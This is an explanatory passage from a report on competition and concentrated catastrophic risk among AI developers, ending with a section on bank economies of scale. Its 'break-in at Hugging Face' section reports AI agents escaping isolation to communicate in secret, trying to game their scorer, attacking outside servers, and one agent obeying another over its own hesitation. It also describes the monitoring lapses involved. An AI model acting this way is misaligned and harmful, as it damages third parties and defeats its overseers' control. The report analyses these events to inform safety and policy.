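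The contest's large share also follows partly from how Gan set up the model. Nobody has measured how much an early lead improves a developer's odds, so Gan chose the value that makes three developers spend half their compute on capability research. No value does this if the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, or if the period is shorter than about 13 months. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were only 5% to 10%. Those estimates should be lower than the model's figure because they did not assume such rapid progress, but the result still depends heavily on a pessimistic starting point.

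The effect of the number of developers also depends on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one developer to five in Gan's calculations.

Less racing also makes safety work more effective. If all three developers raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of a catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance falls to 4%.

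Sharing research, like having few developers, can weaken the contest. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real developers publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish. But Gan's result suggests that racing depends heavily on whether the winner can keep its advantage, however many competitors it has.

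### When competition makes products safer

In other markets, companies often compete by making safer products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such a mistake damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. The supplier and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training to prevent it.

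An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Suppose there are five agencies with moderately similar services, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, they aim for about 1.5 times as much safety training as would maximise their joint profit.

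Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five reduces the training each aims for by about 17%, because each earns less and has less to gain from lower costs. The supplier may make up the difference, since its own safety work benefits every customer.

But the supplier may also spend too little. Suppose an improvement would save ten agencies $1 million each and cost the supplier $6 million. If the supplier can recover only half the savings through higher fees, it would get back $5 million, so it wouldn't make the improvement, even though the industry as a whole would gain $4 million. With twenty agencies, it would get back $10 million and go ahead. Safety work by the supplier therefore has economies of scale, but bargaining over fees can prevent customers from getting the full benefit.

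Tsoy's result differs from those of the race models mainly because of who suffers the harm. When a travel agency's chatbot makes mistakes, the agency bears the losses and its rivals gain customers. In the race models, one developer's disaster also ruins the careful developers, so they gain nothing from their caution. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

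Customers also need to see a danger before they can respond to it by switching developers. They soon notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but they could not have noticed that Anthropic's biology filters were off for some of its traffic for eleven months. After a large enough catastrophe, they may have no chance to switch.

Frontier developers are in the supplier's position, so the good news about competition applies mostly to their business customers. But those customers can see some dangers. A company that buys an AI agent will care whether it stays within its authorised tasks, and failure to do so was one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Competition may push developers to fix such faults, but it may do little about those that customers never see.

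### What larger profits would pay for

Even if a dominant developer felt less pressure, it could afford to go faster. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* points out that a few companies earning monopoly profits would have more money for powerful models than many companies earning small profits. The dominant companies might also use their buying power to get chips and researchers on better terms. Developers in a less competitive market could therefore reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

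Gan's estimates, which give each developer the same compute whether it has one rival or four, leave out the extra compute each might have if there were fewer developers. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a developer that cut its research share from 50% to 11% would need about 4.5 times as much total compute to maintain its speed. If two developers divided the compute of three, each would have only 1.5 times as much. On these rough figures, the weaker incentive to race outweighs the extra compute, unless monopoly profits paid for much more.

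Investors are currently paying for much of the race. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Investors fund the company partly because they hope it will eventually earn large profits, and those profits may be larger if economies of scale leave only one or two developers.

That expectation can intensify the race before any developer drops out. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and an early lead improves the odds of winning as much as before, the three developers in Gan's model spend 8% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 49%. If the prize is three-quarters, they spend 95%, and the chance is 81%. Economies of scale could therefore increase racing before the market settles and reduce it afterward.

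A settled monopoly would face less pressure to race, which would allow it to take more care but wouldn't give it a reason to. Customers who cannot switch have less power to punish a poor product, which would weaken the pressure in Tsoy's model. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* also warns that a company with so much at stake would lobby harder, making it more difficult for governments to enforce safety rules.

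### Leading in order to make others careful

A company may think the race is dangerous and still try to win it. Amodei defended Anthropic's place at the frontier by arguing that others are more likely to copy a leader. A related argument is that somebody will lead anyway, so it had better be a company that cares about safety. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* considered this argument in 2023, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both published statements about putting safety first. It replied that both companies still needed profits, and that investors such as Microsoft and Google might weaken their commitment to safety.

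The race models give the argument some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far ahead can be safe and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader with a small advantage can slow down, let its rival catch up, and then keep pace with it safely, if the rival also stops racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too.

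By Gan's figures, rivals' response could be modest. If one of the three developers cuts its capability research from 50% of its compute to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. With three developers, rivals slow down in response to a small cut if the prize is worth more than three times the value of one company, and speed up if it is worth less.

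The same model gives some reason to doubt that a developer should join the race. With two developers, the chance of a catastrophe is 53%. If a third joined and then almost stopped its capability research, the chance would be 57%. The comparison is rough, because the model's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of developers. But a company that almost stopped its research would also lose its lead and the influence the lead was supposed to bring.

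In Polborn's model, the number of developers and the developer that most wants to win determine everyone's level of restriction. A more careful company that joins therefore affects the race only by adding a competitor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds, in an argument about competing states, that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so an attempt to lead safely can help create the competition that makes safety difficult. This challenges the assumption among supporters of racing that each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

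None of these models includes the benefits of leadership that Amodei values most, such as rivals copying better safety methods or governments listening to the leading company. They mainly test whether restraint by one developer slows the others. The record on influence is mixed. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of frontier AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

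## How scale concentrates catastrophic risk

Even if developers never raced, having only a few of them could concentrate catastrophic risk, so that harms come together instead of separately.

Concentrated risk is different from high total risk. A hundred small developers that each have a 10% chance a year of a minor, unrelated accident would produce about ten accidents a year, but almost certainly never a hundred at once. Concentrated risk also differs from market concentration, which measures companies' shares of sales. If ten companies sold the same model under ten names, the market would look competitive, yet one flaw could disable all ten products. Political power can become concentrated without an accident, since a company could use a perfectly reliable model to gain improper influence over a government.

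Financial economists distinguish systematic risk from systemic risk. Systematic risk is risk that many parties share, so spreading investments among them does not remove it. Systemic risk is risk to the system as a whole. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that shared exposure to one model turns the risk from AI agents into systemic risk.

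### One developer or five

Suppose every developer has a 1% chance of an accident each year, whatever its size, and accidents at different developers are independent. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If a single developer serves the whole market, the chance is 1%.

If harm is proportional to market share, and a failure of the whole market does 100 units of harm, then an accident at one of five equal developers does 20 units. The expected loss is 5 × 1% × 20 = 1 unit a year. With a single developer it is 1% × 100, which is also 1 unit. But with a single developer, the chance of suffering all 100 units of harm in a given year is 1 in 100. With five, all of them would have to fail in the same year, and the chance of that is 1 in 10 billion.

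If any one accident would kill everyone, market share makes no difference and having fewer developers is safer. If each developer independently has a 1% chance of such an accident each year, the yearly chance of extinction is 4.9% with five developers and 1% with one. Over 50 years, it is 92% with five and 39% with one.

Both cases fit one formula. If an accident at a developer with market share m does 100 × m^γ units of harm, then N equal developers, each with accident probability p, have an expected loss of:

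100 × p × N^(1 − γ)

When γ is 1, the number of developers has no effect on the expected loss. When γ is 0, every accident is equally harmful, as with an engineered pandemic that spreads no matter how few customers the developer had. When γ is 2, the expected loss is 0.2 units with five developers and 1 unit with a single developer. Values above 1 are plausible for service failures, because a hospital that loses one supplier can switch to another only if another exists.

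### Failures with a common cause

Developers that share training methods, suppliers or software may fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. The table keeps each of the five developers' total risk at 1% a year but varies the share from causes that would affect all five at once.

| Part of each developer's risk that has a common cause | Chance of at least one accident | Chance that all five fail together |
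|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Five developers become more like a single developer as they share more causes of failure. If harm is proportional to market share, the expected loss stays at 1 unit in every row, but the protection against losing everything disappears. If a single accident would be fatal, however, shared causes make five developers less dangerous, because their failures tend to coincide and there are fewer occasions on which any of them fails.

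Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a similar result for groups of AI agents. They split each agent's action into a part that corrects a gap between the current state and the truth, such as a mispriced share, and a remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the group's average remainder is:

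(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. If ρ is 0.5, the average of five agents has 60% of one agent's variance, and the average of a million still has about 50%. Backup systems therefore protect against independent faults but do little about shared ones.

### One model in many places

Using one model for many tasks spreads the cost of training, but it also means that a flaw in the model can affect all of those tasks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. It warns that a flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every application built on that model. Insurers call this accumulation risk, because one event can cause claims from many customers. The market share somewhat overstates the danger, since each company maintains several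 families of models that fail in different ways.

Customers can add to the problem even when each one chooses sensibly. If every bank picks the best available model, they may all pick the same one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk.

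Buying from different developers helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

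Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people might choose it too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By Ross and colleagues' formula, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error variance by only 15%, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2. The human figures come from earlier research, though. Some correlation would also remain even if the models reasoned quite differently, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

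Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. After adjusting for how the models responded to mispricing, more capable pairs behaved more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. Adding more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. The link with capability is less certain than it would be with 21 independent observations, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs.

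Similar behaviour among AI agents can help or harm a market. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, prices moved closer to the asset's true value when AI agents replaced random traders. But when every agent read the same commentary falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 42% with the false commentary.

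These studies measure exam answers, forecasts and simulated trades, which are very different from catastrophes. They give good reason to doubt that five developers' models would fail independently, but they can't show which row of the table is closest to the truth. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research on predicting single points of failure in AI. In October 2026, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* still treated estimating such risks from real data as an unsolved problem.

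### Weights, safety methods and decisions

A large developer also keeps very valuable weights in few places. If thieves have an independent 2% chance each year of stealing the weights of each of five developers, the chance that they get at least one frontier model is 9.6%. A single developer would be safer as long as its own annual chance of theft stayed below 9.6%. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) note in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that a single project would be easier to secure because it would have fewer points of attack. But its weights might be worth more, which could attract more capable thieves.

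Having fewer developers can also mean that fewer safety methods are tried. If five developers each use a different method to control their models, and each method independently has a 30% chance of failing once models become more capable, the chance that all five fail is 0.24%. A lone developer with one method has a 30% chance of having nothing that works. The benefit of having several methods depends on developers noticing their failures in time and copying a method that works, and it shrinks if all five methods are variations on the same idea. A large developer could fund several methods itself, but the same managers would decide which ones to keep.

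The managers of a large developer can affect millions of people with one decision. In 2026, critics attacked an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. A small developer could adopt the same policy, but its customers could more easily go elsewhere.

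### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both nonprofits.

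Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

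The harm was far from catastrophic, but the number of agents clearly contributed to it. Running many copies can make a rare event likely. If each agent had a 1-in-10,000 chance of setting up a message board, 100 agents would have a 1% chance of producing one, and 30,000 would have a 95% chance. Once the board existed, the agents could divide up the work. Wijk and colleagues concluded that together they reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some others gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group.

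About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, so a common cause partly explains their behaviour. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to cheat by probing the test systems had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model. Any copy might therefore have behaved similarly.

The agents also influenced one another. After one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. In another case, an agent hesitated because the action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when a second agent told it to. A few agents refused to join. The common-cause calculation leaves out the way one failure can make the next more likely.

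The size of the model seems to have mattered less. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available and was used for most of the other 5% of the agents. A smaller developer would have lacked the computing power to run tens of thousands of agents, some for days.

OpenAI's size didn't ensure that it used the safeguards it had. It had built a system to monitor models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests, much as Anthropic's biology filters had been off for its contractors. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One internal team had seen agents leaving messages as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. This kind of communication failure is probably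 more likely in a large company, although a small one may have nobody monitoring its agents.

The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* reported that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed similar incidents soon after the OpenAI incident. METR had also documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This suggests that agents across the industry tend to break rules in pursuit of a task, and that OpenAI's scale helped turn this tendency into a coordinated attack. These cases are also evidence that developers' failures may not be independent.

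Even the investigation relied on a model that had taken part. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts because they could not have read them all in the six days they had. The model made errors and often accepted the rogue agents' view of events. The researchers saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Kim and colleagues found a related weakness in AI graders, which tend to mark a wrong answer as correct if they would have made the same mistake.

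A few people also controlled what outsiders could examine. The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that OpenAI limited the investigation mainly to the week of the attack. The investigators could not run the internal model themselves. They received unredacted transcripts and did not object to OpenAI's few redactions, so their access was unusually good, but it depended on the company's consent.

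Concentration made the response easier. OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. No company could have withdrawn the model if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

### The case for and against dispersal

People who favour more developers argue that concentration makes mistakes harder to find. Konwinski writes that "safety is error correction", and that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because many people could challenge assumptions openly. Universities now have almost no access to frontier systems, so Konwinski proposes a research commons with enough compute for frontier research outside the large companies.

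Adding reviewers helps less if they all tend to miss the same faults. If five reviewers each miss half of all faults independently, together they miss about 3%. But if 30% of faults are invisible to every reviewer, adding more reviewers can't bring the share missed below 30%. Researchers with different training and incentives may see faults that a developer's own staff overlook, whereas five teams that all use the same AI system may add little.

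This problem also affects the proposal in *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) to rely on thousands of specialised models instead of a few large ones. Software called a router would send each question to a suitable model, and independent "judge" models would assess the answers. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which sells such routing, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Specialised models would be easier to test, since each handles a narrower range of tasks. But judges with correlated errors would not be independent, and a router that everyone used would become a new single point of failure.

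Critics can also overstate the harm from using one system everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. This responds to the fear that an algorithm used by every employer would shut some people out of work. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect and correct. They still find that several different algorithms usually give better information, unless the single system combines them all.

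Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs doesn't apply to accidents, because the total number of victims isn't fixed. Their argument about correction partly applies, because a developer that finds a flaw in a widely used model can repair it for every customer at once, but this helps only if the developer finds the flaw before the harm is done.

The main argument against dispersal is that more developers means more people who could cause a disaster, even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each take an action alone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody takes it more often than is best. If each developer has a 10% chance of mistaking a disastrous experiment for a useful one, the chance that somebody runs it is 41% with five independent developers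 and 88% with twenty.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* replies that careful developers would learn from one another's restraint. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five developers has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. A developer with favourable evidence might estimate a 70% chance that the experiment is good. But its decision matters only if the other four have held back, which suggests that all four had unfavourable evidence. Taking this into account lowers the estimate to 7%, so the developer should hold back too.

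That reply works only if the other developers' restraint reflects their judgement of the danger. They may instead lack the compute or not have thought of the experiment. Frontier developers also compete for profit, which gives them a reason to act even when others' caution should worry them.

More people need to be able to inspect models to find their errors, but the danger comes from more people being able to train, release or run them without restraint. Spreading development across more developers helps most when harms are local and reversible, because others can learn from a failure and replace what was lost. It is most dangerous when a single irreversible act could kill everyone, but a lone developer's undetected mistake would also be hardest to survive in that case.

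Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether one Western project to build AGI would be better than several. In a summary published by Forethought, they tentatively guess that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power. That objection would remain even if a single project had fewer accidents.

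## How bank studies separated efficiency from risk-taking and subsidy

Economics textbooks have long predicted that large banks cost less to run, relative to their size, than small ones. A large bank can spread the cost of its computer systems over more customers. It also makes more loans, so its losses are more predictable and it can hold less money in reserve for each loan. If each borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year, independently of the others, the share that default typically differs from 2% by about 1.4 percentage points at a bank with 100 loans and by 0.14 points at a bank with 10,000.

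For decades, economists who studied banks' accounts could not find economies of scale at large banks. *On being the right size* (Haldane, 2012) traces how the estimates changed. Studies of data from the 1980s found that economies of scale ran out at about $100 million of assets, and studies in the 1990s raised the figure to about $10 billion. Some studies of data from the 2000s found economies of scale at banks with $1 trillion or more in assets.

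Information technology probably made it cheaper to run a very large bank, and American banks had become freer to operate across the country. Hughes and Mester think newer studies also found more economies of scale partly because their methods accounted for the risks that banks choose to take, which older studies had overlooked. But an implicit subsidy could also explain the newer results, because it lets the largest banks borrow cheaply, which can look like efficiency. Economists therefore had to account for both risk-taking, which could hide economies of scale, and subsidy, which could be mistaken for them.

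### Four banks with different risks

Hughes and Mester explain the first error with a diagram that plots a bank's expected return against its risk. Point A represents a small bank. Points B, C and D represent a larger bank, which spreads its lending over more borrowers and can therefore earn a higher expected return at any given level of risk. The larger bank takes less risk than the small bank at B, the same risk at C, and more at D.

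The table adds invented costs to the diagram. The larger bank makes 10% more loans than the small one in every case.

| Bank | Risk | Cost | Scale measure, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (small) | – | $100 million | – |
| B (larger) | Lower than A | $107 million | 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43 |
| C (larger) | Same as A | $109 million | 10 ÷ 9 = 1.11 |
| D (larger) | Higher than A | $111 million | 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 |

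Bank D costs the most to run because its higher interest rates attract riskier borrowers, and it needs more staff to check and monitor them. In return it expects to earn more. D could have made the same number of loans at A's level of risk for $109 million, which shows that there are economies of scale. An economist who compared only the costs of A and D would miss them and conclude that larger banks have diseconomies of scale, because D's costs also reflect the extra risk its managers chose to take.

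Banks have different reasons to choose a point like B or D. Hughes and Mester draw on a 1984 theory by Alan Marcus, in which a bank with valuable prospects stays cautious because it would lose those prospects if it failed. A bank with poor prospects has less to lose, and may gain more from risky lending if deposit insurance or a rescue would cover part of its losses. Two banks of the same size can therefore have very different costs even if their managers are equally competent.

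### Adding the choice of risk to the cost function

A cost function is a formula that predicts a firm's costs from what it produces and the prices it pays. The standard version for banks is:

C(y, n, w, k) = the lowest spending that can produce y

Here y is the bank's output, such as loans and securities, and n is the amount of loans and other assets on which borrowers have stopped paying. The prices of staff, buildings and borrowed money are w, and k is equity capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Including n and k partly accounts for risk, but the function leaves out what the bank earns, so it cannot be used to distinguish a bank that employs extra staff wastefully from one that employs them to manage risky loans with high interest rates.

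Hughes and Mester start instead from what managers want. For a given output, managers choose the after-tax profit π and the inputs x, such as labour and borrowed money, that give the highest value of:

U(π, x; y, n, p, r, k)

U ranks the bank's possible plans. p is the average interest rate on the bank's assets and r is the rate on a risk-free investment, so the gap between them indicates how much risk the bank has taken on. Managers can choose only plans that are technically possible and whose profit equals revenue minus cost. They may accept a lower profit in exchange for less risk, which the standard function does not allow.

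The cost of the plan they choose is then:

C = revenue − profit before tax

Once Hughes and Mester have estimated this function from banks' accounts, they calculate the scale measure for each bank:

scale measure = C ÷ Σ yᵢ × (∂C/∂yᵢ + ∂C/∂k × ∂k/∂yᵢ)

The sum covers the bank's different kinds of output. The term ∂C/∂yᵢ is the cost of one more unit of output i, and the other term accounts for the extra equity capital managers would choose to hold as that output grows. The calculation holds p, n and the other signs of risk fixed, so it compares A with C rather than D.

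If managers cared only about profit, this model would reduce to the standard one. Hughes and Mester tested that possibility and firmly rejected it in each of the three years they studied. They also found that the model's predictions of profit and its riskiness explained at least 94% of the variation in the stock-market values of listed banks. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because large banks have both higher profits and higher market values.

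The method depends on interest rates being a good sign of risk. But a bank with few local competitors can charge high rates without lending to riskier borrowers, so its market power could appear as risk in the model.

### Economies of scale at every size of bank

Hughes and Mester applied both models to American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They had accounts for 1,855 of them in 2003, 842 in 2007 and 856 in 2010. In 2007, the companies' assets ranged from $72 million to $2.19 trillion. The table gives the average scale measures for 2007.

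| Bank's assets | Number of banks | Standard model | Model with chosen risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $0.8 billion | 328 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| $0.8–2 billion | 299 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| $2–10 billion | 155 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| $10–50 billion | 31 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| $50–100 billion | 12 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Over $100 billion | 17 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| All banks | 842 | 0.97 | 1.14 |

In the standard model, costs rise roughly in proportion to output. In the model that treats risk as the bank's choice, a 10% increase in output raises costs by 8.8% for the average bank and by only 7.5% for a bank with over $100 billion of assets.

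The models' estimates differ even more for the largest banks in 2010, shortly after the financial crisis. The standard model gives a scale measure of 0.84, which means large diseconomies, while the model with chosen risk gives 1.43. For 2003 the figures are 1.01 and 1.36. The treatment of risk therefore affects the estimates more than the year of the data does.

The estimates for the largest banks are also less certain than those for the whole industry. There were only 17 such banks in 2007, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.08 to 1.59 for their average. When Hughes and Mester removed banks with very unusual mixes of products, 12 of the 17 remained and the average fell to 1.27, which still indicates economies of scale, but smaller ones.

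### Three tests for the effect of an expected rescue

Hughes and Mester then tested whether the largest banks' advantage came from lenders' belief that the government would rescue those banks. They treated banks with more than $100 billion in assets as possibly too big to fail.

They first pointed to the economies of scale at small banks. A bank with $500 million of assets is not too big to fail, so an expected rescue cannot explain the 1.12 in the table, though it could explain part of the rise from 1.12 to 1.34.

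In another test, they removed the 17 largest banks, re-estimated the model and used it to predict the scale measure of the omitted banks. The prediction was 1.35, almost the same as before. This is good evidence that the 17 banks did not distort the original estimate, but the prediction depends on a pattern found among banks with up to $100 billion of assets still holding at more than $2 trillion.

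The third test replaced the interest rates that the largest banks paid with the median rates that smaller banks paid. In 2007, the largest banks paid an average of 4.3% on borrowed funds other than US deposits, while banks with less than $0.8 billion of assets paid 5.7%. Even with the smaller banks' rates, the largest banks' scale measure was 1.35.

That result is less surprising because the model already accounts for each bank's borrowing rates. A bank that pays less interest but uses as much borrowed money and labour does not count as more efficient. But the test holds the bank's products and risks fixed, and cheap borrowing may have influenced both.

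### What it would cost to break up the largest banks

If large banks are more efficient, breaking them up would raise their total costs. The 17 largest banks held $9.1 trillion of assets in 2007, and Hughes and Mester estimated their total annual cost at $410 billion. If regulators split each bank in half and the halves kept the same mix of products, that cost would rise to $506 billion.

But smaller banks usually offer different products. For instance, they do much less trading and make fewer off-balance-sheet commitments. If the halves adopted the product mix of banks their own size, the total cost would fall to $348 billion, about $61 billion less than before the split. Whether this would be a real saving depends on how much customers valued the lost products, which Hughes and Mester did not estimate.

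They also considered splitting the 17 banks into many banks with $100 billion of assets each. Total costs would be $1.48 trillion, more than three times the starting figure, if the new banks kept the original products, but $360 billion if they offered the products of smaller banks.

The estimates that keep the original products rely on a straight-line approximation. If s is the scale measure at a bank's current size, splitting the bank in half multiplies its cost by:

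2 − 1/s

When s is 1.3, the cost rises by 23%, in line with Hughes and Mester's result. If each 1% cut in output instead reduced cost by the same percentage at every size, the cost would rise by only 17%. The choice of approximation matters far more for deeper cuts. Splitting a $2 trillion bank into twenty would multiply its cost by 5.4 under the straight-line method but by only 2 under the constant-percentage method. The $1.48 trillion figure is therefore much less reliable than the $506 billion figure.

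Neither figure includes the harm from a banking crisis. *The Future of Large Internationally Active Banks* points out that people who want to break up the largest banks may either doubt that economies of scale exist or think that a safer financial system would be worth losing them. Boyd and Heitz (2014) take the second view in *The social costs and benefits of TBTF banks; A bounding exercise*, calculating that the cost of the added risk to the financial system is always much larger than the possible benefit of economies of scale. According to Haldane, an earlier version of their study found that even the lowest available estimate of the crisis's cost was about ten times the highest available estimate of the benefit.

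Hughes and Mester argue that strict size limits would give banks a strong reason to find ways around them, perhaps by moving business outside the regulated industry. They do not claim that the benefits of size outweigh the risk to the financial system.

### How to estimate the funding subsidy

Creditors charge a bank less interest if they expect it to be rescued. Economists call this saving the bank's funding subsidy. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this year, and its creditors would lose 40% of their money if it did. Their expected loss is 0.8%. If they think a rescue is 75% likely, the expected loss falls to 0.2%, so they can charge 0.6 percentage points less. On $500 billion of debt, the bank saves $3 billion a year.

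Creditors' beliefs are hard to observe directly, but some credit-rating agencies give a bank two ratings. The standalone rating reflects the bank's own strength, while the support rating also allows for help from the government. Economists look up the average interest rates, or yields, on bonds with each rating and calculate:

yearly subsidy = debt × (yield at standalone rating − yield at support rating)

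If bonds with the standalone rating yield 5% and those with the support rating yield 4.4%, the subsidy on $500 billion of debt is again $3 billion.

Haldane used this method for the 29 banks that international regulators considered most important to the financial system. From 2002 to 2007, their support ratings averaged 1.3 steps above their standalone ratings, which put the total subsidy at about $70 billion a year, or roughly half their after-tax profits. By 2009, after governments had rescued many banks, the gap had grown to more than three steps and the estimated subsidy to over $700 billion.

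Siegert and Willison (2015), in *Estimating the extent of the 'too big to fail' problem*, identify several weaknesses in the method. A support rating may include expected help from a parent company or a large shareholder, which is not a public subsidy. The two ratings sometimes apply to different companies in the same banking group. The method also assumes that investors treat a high rating the same way whether it comes from a bank's own strength or from an expected rescue.

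Yields can matter as much as the ratings. One study that Siegert and Willison review estimated the subsidy to four British banks at more than £120 billion in 2009 and just under £40 billion in 2010, although the average gap between the ratings had not changed. The fall came from changes in bond yields and in the banks' debts. Mistaken ratings can still create a real subsidy, because a bank borrows more cheaply if investors believe its rating, even if the government would never rescue it.

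Economists can avoid relying on ratings by comparing the interest that large and small banks pay, after allowing for differences in risk. Beyhaghi, D'Souza and Roberts (2013), in *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector*, found that Canada's six largest banks paid 0.8 percentage points less than smaller banks on deposits and 0.7 points less on subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. The large banks may have paid less on deposits partly because customers accept less interest in return for better service, such as more branches. Investors may also accept lower yields on large banks' bonds because those bonds are easier to sell.

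An expected rescue can also encourage risk-taking. In 1984, after the rescue of the bank Continental Illinois, a senior American official admitted that the country's eleven largest banks were too big to fail. Siegert and Willison report that before this statement, investors demanded about 0.15 percentage points more yield from a bank of any size when its rating fell by one step. Afterwards, they still demanded only 0.15 points more from the banks believed to be too big to fail, but 0.40 points more from other banks. Taking more risk therefore raised borrowing costs much less for the banks believed to be too big to fail, so a subsidy may also have helped push some banks towards point D.

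### Davies and Tracey's opposite result

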